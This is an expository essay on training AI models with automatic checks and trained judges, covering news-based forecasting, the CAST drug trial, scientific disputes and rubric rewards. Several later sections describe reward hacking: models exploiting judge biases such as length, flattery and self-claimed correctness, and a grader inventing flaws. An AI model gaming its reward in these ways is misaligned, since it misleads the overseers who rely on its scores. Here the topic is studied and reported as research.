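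Building such an archive takes a lot of earlier work. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models produced the baseline that the AI models trained on. Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a similar point in *Michael Nielsen*, an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, about DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, AlphaFold. It learned from about 180,000 structures, which had taken scientists decades and several billion dollars to measure.

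### Questions from old news

For political and economic events, the archive is the news. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used it to train a forecaster as follows:

1. A language model read 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. It wrote up to three questions about each, with short answers taken from the article. A typical question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date.
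2. A second model discarded questions that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best one per article, and removed hints. More than 40% of the chosen questions had contained the answer itself. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, saw a question and up to five excerpts from news at least a month older than the answer. It gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, and did this eight times.
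4. Another model compared the guesses with the recorded answer, and GRPO did the rest.

Writing the training questions cost $2,200. The final run took about 1,000 chip-hours, or $3,000 at the price assumed earlier.

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, because someone who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. The team therefore based the reward on a version of the *Brier score*, which penalizes the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened. A guess with stated probability q gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its real confidence.

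On hard questions, though, this score barely rewards guessing. At p = 5%, the best possible average is 0.0025, compared with 0 for claiming no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every correct guess. This raises the average reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525 without changing which probability is best to state. With the added point, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

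They tested their model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, taken from news outlets they had not trained on. It got a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though some larger models gave the right answer more often. All the models tended to do worse on events in later months, which were further from their training data.

### Leaks and shared causes

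A model can do well on old questions by finding out what happened instead of forecasting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that could have been asked in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100? A test in 2025 could use this question only if the answer was already known, and the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model could therefore deduce from the date of the test that the answer was no.

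Search engines can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the results were full of American politics, because today's search engine connects that date with the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search and used fixed monthly snapshots of the news. When they did not remove leaked answers from their training questions, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

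The archive also goes out of date. A question is useful only if the answer isn't in the model's training text, and each new language model is trained on more recent news than the last. Researchers can write new questions, but only about the months since that text ends, so models can't be trained this way to forecast ten years ahead.

There is also less to learn from the questions than their number suggests. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test that starts in September 2024 and asks about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a forecaster who simply assumes one winner will score very well half the time. If half of a model's attempts in training assumed a Republican win, those attempts would earn higher rewards on hundreds of questions, and the model would learn that assumption as if it were a skill.

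If n results have an average correlation of r with one another, a standard formula shows that their average is about as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

Training in date order would stop a model from learning about an election before it answers questions about the primaries. But Paleka and colleagues note that the model would then practise only short-range forecasts, because it would already have learned what happened up to that point. Chandak and colleagues tried training with and without date order and saw no notable difference.

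A model trained this way can beat commercial models and still forecast poorly. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and let it search the web through filters that removed later information. On 265 new questions it averaged 0.254 on the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and three other commercial models did worse. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than any of these models. The market's own prices, which the models could not see, scored 0.189.

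Training did help in that experiment. The gap between stated confidence and actual results shrank by 31%, and the model stopped leaving a fifth of the questions unanswered. The questions were also hard, because the team had kept only those to which the market gave a probability between 10% and 90%. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results in an earlier study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They estimated from a simulation that bets based on their model's forecasts would have returned more than 10%.

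### Why old records say little about a new drug

A forecaster only has to say what will happen, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen both with it and without it. For a new drug, nobody has recorded what happens to patients who take it.

Finding out whether a drug works is slow because the outcomes that matter most, such as death, are often rare. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain condition die within a year, and a new drug would reduce this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, a trial needs to follow about 6,700 patients in each group for a year. If the benefit takes five years to appear, the trial has to follow patients for five years.

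Hospital records contain millions of outcomes for older drugs, but doctors don't prescribe at random. If they give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, the people who take it may die at a higher rate than those who don't, even if the drug helps. Trials avoid this by assigning patients to treatments at random.

Researchers often shorten the wait with a surrogate measure. McCredie and Scales (2016), in *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research*, explain that early studies typically use surrogates to inform larger trials that can measure survival. This saves years if the surrogate and survival change together, but in the 1980s doctors encountered a case where they didn't.

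### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and leaves the patient with extra heartbeats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die, and several drugs suppressed the beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. A recorder worn for a day could count a patient's extra beats, but detecting an effect on survival would take a large trial.

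A pilot study in the 1980s compared four such drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. The study was too small to show any effect on deaths, according to a trial registry page from Veeva. With about 100 patients in each group, even a drug that doubled the death rate from 4% to 8% would have caused only about four extra deaths, which could easily have happened by chance.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough. Its first stage used the surrogate as a quick check to screen patients. One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and only these patients went on to the main trial. They were then randomly assigned to keep taking the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to take a placebo.

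The organizers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989 because too many were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia but increased them. After a year, 93% of the patients on the drugs had avoided both cardiac arrest and death from arrhythmia, compared with 96% on a placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

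No amount of additional heartbeat data would have revealed this. The older records correctly showed that patients with more extra beats died more often, but they couldn't show what would happen if a drug removed the beats. A model trained on those records would have learned the same correlation that misled the doctors. If it had searched for drugs that suppress extra beats, it would have earned high rewards for finding encainide. Reddy and Karmakar's formula implies that a harder search finds a worse drug when the correlation between score and true quality is negative.

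Retraining the scorer on true results, as Reddy and Karmakar did with programs, would have been slow here. The first reliable correction took ten months and more than a thousand patients, and it covered two drugs.

An earlier trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had given a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on a placebo. Among the patients still available for testing at week six, severe arrhythmias were much rarer on the drug (2 of 24, against 13 of 34), and the researchers concluded that it was effective against arrhythmia. That comparison left out the patients who had died. The team ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, so few people could have seen the warning, and a model trained on the medical literature of the 1980s would have missed it too.

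Philosophers of medicine usually cite CAST to argue that trials deserve more trust than reasoning about how a drug works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that the philosopher Holman thinks the case can't support this conclusion, because drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence. If he is right, a surrogate can become accepted partly because it is profitable, and a model trained on the literature will learn that bias.

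Even a result this clear covers only certain patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that most people in CAST had recently had a heart attack and relatively few had received surgery or other procedures to restore blood flow. Guidelines later warned against giving flecainide to patients with many other kinds of heart disease, without data on those patients.

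To help test a surrogate, researchers can collect past trials that measured both the surrogate and survival, and see whether the drugs that improved the surrogate also improved survival. But each trial then counts as a single data point, however many patients it had.

### Parallax, Neptune and Vulcan

Scientists may not know in advance which observation will settle whether a theory is right. In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel used examples from his interview with Nielsen to argue that RLVR may suit science badly, because checking a major theory can take decades or centuries and early evidence may favor the wrong side. He was responding to many people's expectation that AI will be especially good at science because experiments can check theories much as tests check code.

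His main example is the idea that the Earth goes around the Sun, which Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called *parallax*. The stars are so far away that nobody measured a shift until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel found one of about a third of an arcsecond, the width of a quarter seen from ten miles.

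Patel adds that when Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centered one and no simpler. However, when the historian Owen Gingerich compared tables based on the two models in the 1970s, he found errors of similar size. He also found no evidence for the popular story that astronomers had kept adding circles to Ptolemy's model over the centuries. Either way, accuracy gave nobody a reason to switch, so a program that scored the two models on the data of 1543 would not have picked Copernicus's.

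In Patel's second example, two planets strayed from the paths Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed the deviation of Uranus to an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. He explained Mercury's deviation the same way. Astronomers named the proposed planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century because Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong, as Einstein showed in 1915.

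The reasoning was the same in both cases, so no judge of reasoning alone could have told them apart. Neptune's position worked like a certificate, since anyone with a good telescope could look there. But no such check could show that Vulcan didn't exist, because a believer could always say that the planet was too small to see or hidden by dust.

Better measurements can even count against a theory that is largely right. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the weights of all atoms are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5, so his followers suggested that half multiples might be allowed, but more careful measurements gave 35.46. Almost a century later, chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, which weigh close to 35 and 37 and occur in a ratio of about three to one. Until then, a training program that rewarded agreement with the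 data would have penalized Prout's idea more heavily as the data improved.

### What astronomers knew before 1838

Patel acknowledges that most astronomers had accepted a moving Earth long before Bessel's measurement. They were right to accept it, so they must have had some earlier signal. He attributes their success to judgment and heuristics that nobody understands well enough to turn into a training reward.

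Much of the earlier evidence was more concrete. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's, which is impossible in Ptolemy's model. When Mercury crossed the Sun in 1631, Johannes Kepler's tables, based on elliptical orbits, predicted its position to within half a degree, while tables based on Ptolemy or Copernicus were off by four or five degrees. Neither result ruled out Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. But in 1729 James Bradley reported that stars shift by about 20 arcseconds each year because the Earth is moving through their light, much as rain seems to slant toward someone who is running. This was direct evidence of the Earth's motion, more than a century before Bessel's.

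In the interview, Nielsen answers that Newton's theory explained planets, falling objects and tides with a single set of ideas. Part of this case takes minutes to check. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate toward the Earth at 9.8/60², or 0.0027 meters per second squared. Its actual acceleration, calculated from the radius r and period T of its orbit as 4π²r/T², is also 0.0027. Newton needed no new observations for this check, and nobody had designed the theory of falling objects to fit the Moon.

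So a theory can gain support quickly by explaining facts it wasn't built to explain, and a program can do the arithmetic. This weakens Patel's claim that the loop is too long, at least for theories that give numbers. But somebody first has to see that an apple and the Moon belong in the same calculation. Darwin's theory of evolution is a harder case because it won acceptance through a mass of evidence from fossils, geography and animal breeding, with no single calculation to check.

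Patel asked Nielsen whether AI systems could be given a taste for simple and unifying theories in place of a check. Nielsen doubted it, because science gets stuck where the methods that worked before no longer apply. Newton's example is also a reason for caution, since he wrote careful and methodical studies of alchemy during the same 25 years as his mathematical work.

### Training on the history of science

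To train a model on past disputes, as Chandak and colleagues trained theirs on old news, the trainer would give it the evidence as it stood in 1543 or 1859 and have it predict which theory would win. The model's earlier training data would have to exclude everything written after the dispute. Any modern language model has already been trained on text that reveals how these disputes ended, and filtering the questions could not undo that. A suitable model would have much less text to learn from, because far less survives from before 1859 than from the internet age, and less still from before 1543.

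A given model can also learn from each dispute only once. After it learns that Neptune exists, it can no longer forecast what astronomers will find to explain Uranus's irregular orbit. If it is then given the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, it will probably predict another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist.

Even without leaks, there are too few cases. Suppose historians agreed on 50 major disputes with clear winners, and a trained model picked the winner in 35 of them. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The modest training run also used 64 questions in each of its 1,000 updates, so 50 questions would not be enough for one update.

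In the 1990s, physicists noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been, and some hoped for a new theory of gravity. The accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Nielsen guesses that 99.9% of apparent exceptions have similarly ordinary explanations, and he warns that the famous stories are a biased selection. A model trained only on those would learn to give up good theories much too easily.

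Training on all the exceptions would create the opposite problem. Suppose that one anomaly in 1,000 requires a new theory. A model that gives every anomaly a 0.1% chance has an average Brier score of about 0.001, and a perfect forecaster scores zero. Learning to recognize the rare anomaly that, like Mercury's orbit, requires a new theory would therefore improve the average score by only about 0.001, half the difference between the scores of Afifi and colleagues' model and Claude Opus 4.5. A trainer could give the rare cases more weight, but would then be relying on very few examples.

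Patel suggests keeping many research programs going at once, each run by AI systems with different biases that hold on to their ideas for decades, as Prout's followers did. Nobody would have to pick the winner early, but people would still have to decide how to divide money and telescope time among the programs before the answer is known.

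## Trained judges where no automatic check exists

A *trained judge* is a model trained or prompted to score work that no program can check. It can score a research plan in seconds, long before anyone could carry the plan out. At an assumed one cent per judgment, the 512,000 checks in the modest training run would cost $5,120, compared with $5.1 million for expert readers. GRPO can use these scores like any others, but they help only if better work gets higher scores.

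### What a judge's scores are worth

The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in a model's average output when a verifier's scores filter or reweight its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that writes answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is average quality, such as the share of correct answers. The judge gives each answer a score u_g, and a function w turns that score into a weight. The improved output f[w(u_g)] comes from multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

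Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 40% of its attempts, 14 in 35% and 20 in 25%, and the right answer is 12. A judge scores these answers 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, and a filter keeps those that score 8 or more. The right answer now makes up 0.40/0.75, or 53%, of the remaining attempts, up from 40%, so the gap is 13 percentage points. If the judge had scored 12 at 7 and 14 at 9, the filter would have kept only a wrong answer, and the gap would have been −40 points. With this kind of filter, the gap equals Lu and colleagues' verifier gain.

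A model can improve by rating its own answers and training on the ones it rated highest, with no outside check. Song and colleagues tested this on models released up to 2024, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 answers to each of 1,320 school mathematics problems. They concluded that the smallest models could not improve themselves. Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters lost accuracy in six of eight judging setups. But their results include exceptions, such as a Qwen-2 model of the same size that gained 4.6 points in its best setup.

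Larger models had less room to improve, so Song and colleagues also divided the gap by the distance to a perfect score. In the example above, this *relative gap* is 13/60, or 22%. It tended to grow with the computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. When Qwen-2 models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap rose from 1.6% for the smallest model to 14.3% for the largest. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

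Most models also failed to improve at small Sudoku puzzles, although a computer can easily check them. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest improved. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 points. A model may therefore be unable to check a task's answers even when a computer can do so easily.

Self-improvement stopped working within two or three rounds of judging and training, by which time the gap had fallen almost to zero in all four models tested. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers also became less varied. It became more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to find one in many. This loss of variety occurred when a 72-billion-parameter model was the judge, because training reinforced the wrong answers that the judge had accepted. It did not occur when the model's answers were filtered against the true answers.

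Pooling several models' answers can help in training. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered mathematics problems in turn, each given the earlier answers, and the last answer guided the training of all three. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the test, but the gains tended to level off over repeated rounds.

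### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

Song and colleagues expected little gap on questions of fact, where checking takes about the same knowledge as answering. On 3,610 factual questions, the gap was below one point for every model.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could state them. Further training on unrelated facts then sharply reduced their ability to state the invented facts, while recognition declined more slowly.

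Commercial models showed a similar gap on real facts that were neither famous nor obscure. GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

The two studies are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, while the models in the 2024 experiment had to judge their own mistakes. A model is likely to approve a mistake it was inclined to make. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether recognition could improve a model's own answers.

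### A rubric for a dose of bicarbonate

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer. It replaces one vague question about quality with several narrower ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the rubrics because few experts had written any. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

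The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If c_j is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total dose of 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies a slightly simplified version of the rubric to two imaginary answers, one that recommends the whole 780 and another that recommends 150 and explains why but leaves out the calculation.

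| Criterion | Weight | Recommends 780 | Recommends 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why to give only part at first | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Says that the acidity is severe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
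| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 (51%) | 2.6 (49%) |

The risky answer wins even though every criterion is reasonable, because adding up the scores lets good reasoning make up for a bad recommendation. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, so that one serious error can outweigh everything else. This worked better overall.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters using this method. It scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, than a model trained with a judge that had no rubric. But gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both the training and the test, so some of that gain may come from learning to produce responses that gpt-4o-mini scores highly. The gain on a multiple-choice science test with known answers was smaller, at up to 7%.

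In a smaller experiment, a model trained with an unaided judge scored 23.9% on HealthBench. The score was 31.7% when the judge was given a reference answer, and 32.0% when it was given a rubric written without the reference answer. A rubric written from the reference answer raised the score to 35.9%, about the same as a rubric written by people (34.8%).

### Stories compared two at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a story's reward on a criterion such as plot was the share of the other seven that it beat, so five wins earned 5/7, or 0.71. Comparisons can still distinguish between eight good stories when a judge scoring them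 individually would give them all a nine.

During training, the team also added a criterion every 100 updates, giving it half the total weight and splitting the other half equally among the earlier ones. They chose this interval after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about update 100 and then fell.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. They did not read stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that changing the criteria helps comes from model judges. On one set of prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred stories from the model trained with the full method to the original model's 73.9% of the time. The rate was 69.6% when training used a fixed rubric to compare pairs of stories, and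 57.5% when it used a fixed rubric to score stories individually. Comparing pairs therefore accounted for most of the benefit in fiction, while changing the criteria accounted for most of it on HealthBench, where criteria are easier to judge separately.

Comparing pairs of stories costs more than scoring each story once. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt. At a cent per judgment, that costs $3.64, compared with 8 cents for scoring.

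### Research plans nobody carried out

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model to plan research. Another language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. The model in training was given only the goal, while a frozen copy of it graded the plans using the criteria. The copy was no more capable than the original, but the criteria made its task easier.

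Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time and expected them to lead to better results. But on feasibility they favored the trained model only 36% of the time, because its plans were more complicated. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether the trained model's plans would have produced better research.

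### Grading written proofs

Some mathematical proofs exist only in ordinary language, with no formal version for a computer to check. But once someone points out an error in such a proof, confirming it is usually easier than finding it was. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this to train a model that grades proofs and another that writes them:

1. Experts scored a sample of machine-written proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0.
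2. The grader learned to list a proof's errors and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
3. A second model, the *meta-verifier*, checked whether the listed errors existed and justified the score. Its rating multiplied the grader's reward.
4. The proof writer trained on the grader's scores. It also had to grade its own proofs.

The third step closed a loophole that let a grader earn the full reward for correctly giving a flawed proof 0, even if it had invented the flaw it described. With the second check, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they are not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

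The writer's reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for judging its own work accurately. If the grader gives a proof 0.5, a writer that calls the proof perfect receives at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50, while one that describes its errors accurately receives 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. The writer therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and the highest for fixing it.

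As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the team kept retraining the grader on new proofs. The last two rounds needed no human labels. The grader analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported error was real. The team counted a proof as correct if the meta-verifier confirmed no errors.

Repetition makes a weak grader much more reliable if its mistakes are independent. A grader that detects a flaw 10% of the time has a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 tries. But if neither model can detect a certain kind of flaw, all 64 analyses will miss it, and the system will label the proof correct and train the grader to accept more like it.

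The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the trained grader. The system also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a separate set of problems, but this is weaker evidence because the system's own grader scored the proofs.

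### Learning what the judge accepts

The main objection to trained judges is that a model learns to produce whatever scores well, including work that only looks good. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include favoring flattery, long answers, and answers that include claims of their own correctness.

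This helps explain why training against a judge often works at first and does harm later. Suppose the true quality of a model's attempts has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's bias adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ignoring noise, quality then accounts for 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance in the scores. Once the model has learned most of what it can from the judge, the standard deviation of quality may be only 0.5 points. If that of the bias is still 1 point, quality now accounts for 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance, and training mostly rewards bias.

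During Goel and colleagues' training, the frozen copy's scores kept rising, but after about 120 updates the scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, stopped rising as fast. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The team used the version from update 100. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern in 2023. Beyond a certain point, optimizing for one reward model's scores lowered the scores from a second reward model that represented true quality.

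The damage can be much larger. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical consultations with a reward that added up criteria, like the one in the bicarbonate example. Training raised the model's coverage of the rubric by five points, but its score for appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. When two other models compared answers from before and after training without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

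*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal in another medical run. Three leading models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Judges without a rubric have biases too, so a comparison by physicians would be stronger evidence. The human preferences in the story and research-plan studies don't contradict these results, because both teams took steps to limit the problem by changing the criteria or stopping early.

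Inflated scores can also remove the training signal. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric gave no signal for those groups. Some answers had earned high scores by claiming to be correct.

A fixed judge also becomes less useful as the model it trains improves. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the generation-verification gap grew as the judge got larger and shrank as the writer got larger, because a stronger writer's errors are harder to detect.

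### Better judges and better information

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes about whether an answer meets a criterion, but it can't enforce a criterion that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points to precision, relevance and conciseness as qualities a rubric can omit. The run with the 85.8% result used strong judges in training. A company training the most capable model also has no stronger model to use as a judge.

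Extra information can help a judge of any size. Trainers can give the judge reference answers. They can also require it to quote the passage that meets each criterion, as in *OPD Before RL*, so that a claim of correctness alone earns no credit. Tools can do part of the judging. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes verifiers that translate steps of an argument into programs, and others that learn from labels supplied by formal verification software. A tool can check a calculation in a research plan, but not whether the research question is worth asking.

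Trainers can also make the rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each update. When Motwani and colleagues tried a version of this on stories, the win rate against the original model rose from 57.5% to 65.7%, still below the 73.9% their own method reached.

Retraining the judge helps if the new labels contain information it lacked. Reddy and Karmakar's scorer improved because they measured the true quality of a tenth of the programs. DeepSeek produced its automatic labels with extra computation, which can reveal errors the grader sometimes catches but not errors it always misses.

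### Checking the judge against people and results

Even a few outside checks can show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* compared the training judge's scores with those of a stronger model from a different family every 20 updates, and treated it as a warning when one set rose while the other fell. The paper argues that a fixed bias can't cause this because it would shift every score equally, but that holds only if the bias is the same for every answer. If the stronger judge unfairly marks down long answers, its scores will fall as training makes answers longer, even if the answers are getting better.

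Human experts are a more independent check. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, the 225 hours of comparisons in the research-plan study would cost $13,500, which is affordable once but expensive to repeat at every stage of training. To reliably detect a drop in the experts' preference from 70% to 60%, a team would need about 350 judgments of each version, or about $16,000 per version at 45 minutes per judgment.

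Model judges are a poor substitute for individual expert verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the majority verdict of three leading models had an agreement of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus on the research plans. Averages of their verdicts over many plans are more reliable, but averaging can't remove a bias that the judges share.

Expert preferences are also only predictions about which plans will work. A team could test them by carrying out a random sample of the plans. In machine learning this might take days and some computing time, but a medical plan could require a clinical trial.

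### Where the judge's standards come from

A judge can make good answers more common by picking out those a model already produces occasionally. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training drew out planning abilities the model already had. Knowledge that neither the model nor the judge has must come from somewhere else, such as expert labels, reference answers or experiments. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written without reference answers led to similar scores whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (31.9%) or OpenAI's o3-mini (32.4%) wrote them. Giving o3-mini the reference answers made a larger difference, raising the score to 35.9%.

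A judge also reproduces errors and outdated information from its own training data. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. Such a judge could keep approving a drug dose that doctors had abandoned, and its scores would not train another model to stop recommending that dose.

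A judge of research plans can treat earlier researchers' choices as requirements. One of the research goals Goel and colleagues used was to design a system that improves the documentation language models rely on when they use software tools. The grading criteria came from a published paper and included learning by trial and error and deciding when to stop by comparing successive versions. A sound plan that worked differently would lose marks. Although experts considered 84% of the criteria they reviewed necessary for a good plan, someone would have to carry out some of the plans a judge ranked low to find out whether it is rejecting good unconventional ones.

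## Whether cheap checking predicts which fields advance first

The prediction that AI will advance unevenly rests on four claims:

1. Reinforcement learning drives much of AI's recent progress.
2. Reinforcement learning needs cheap checks.
3. A model's gains from this training transfer only partly to tasks it didn't train on.
4. Fields differ in how cheaply anyone can check their results.

If all four are true, fields where results are easy to check should advance faster than others. If any one is false, the prediction is much weaker. For example, if gains transferred completely between fields, training on mathematics would help historians as much as mathematicians, even though no program can check a theory about the fall of Rome.

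### How much reinforcement learning has contributed

Pre-training needs no separate verifier, because the text already contains the next word the model has to predict. Reinforcement learning comes later, in *post-training*, along with other methods such as imitating human examples. If models improved a lot while pre-training stayed the same, post-training probably caused the improvement.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that allow this comparison. They give the *perplexity* of the company's models before post-training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,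 which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

This supports the first claim for those years, although post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text. But pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a large jump between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. These gains don't depend on verifiers, so the argument for uneven progress is weaker for late-2026 models than for 2025 models.

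### Cheap checks also help after training

The evidence supports the second claim well. DeepSeek's run needed about 5.3 million checks. Where no check exists, trained judges can substitute only until the model learns to exploit them.

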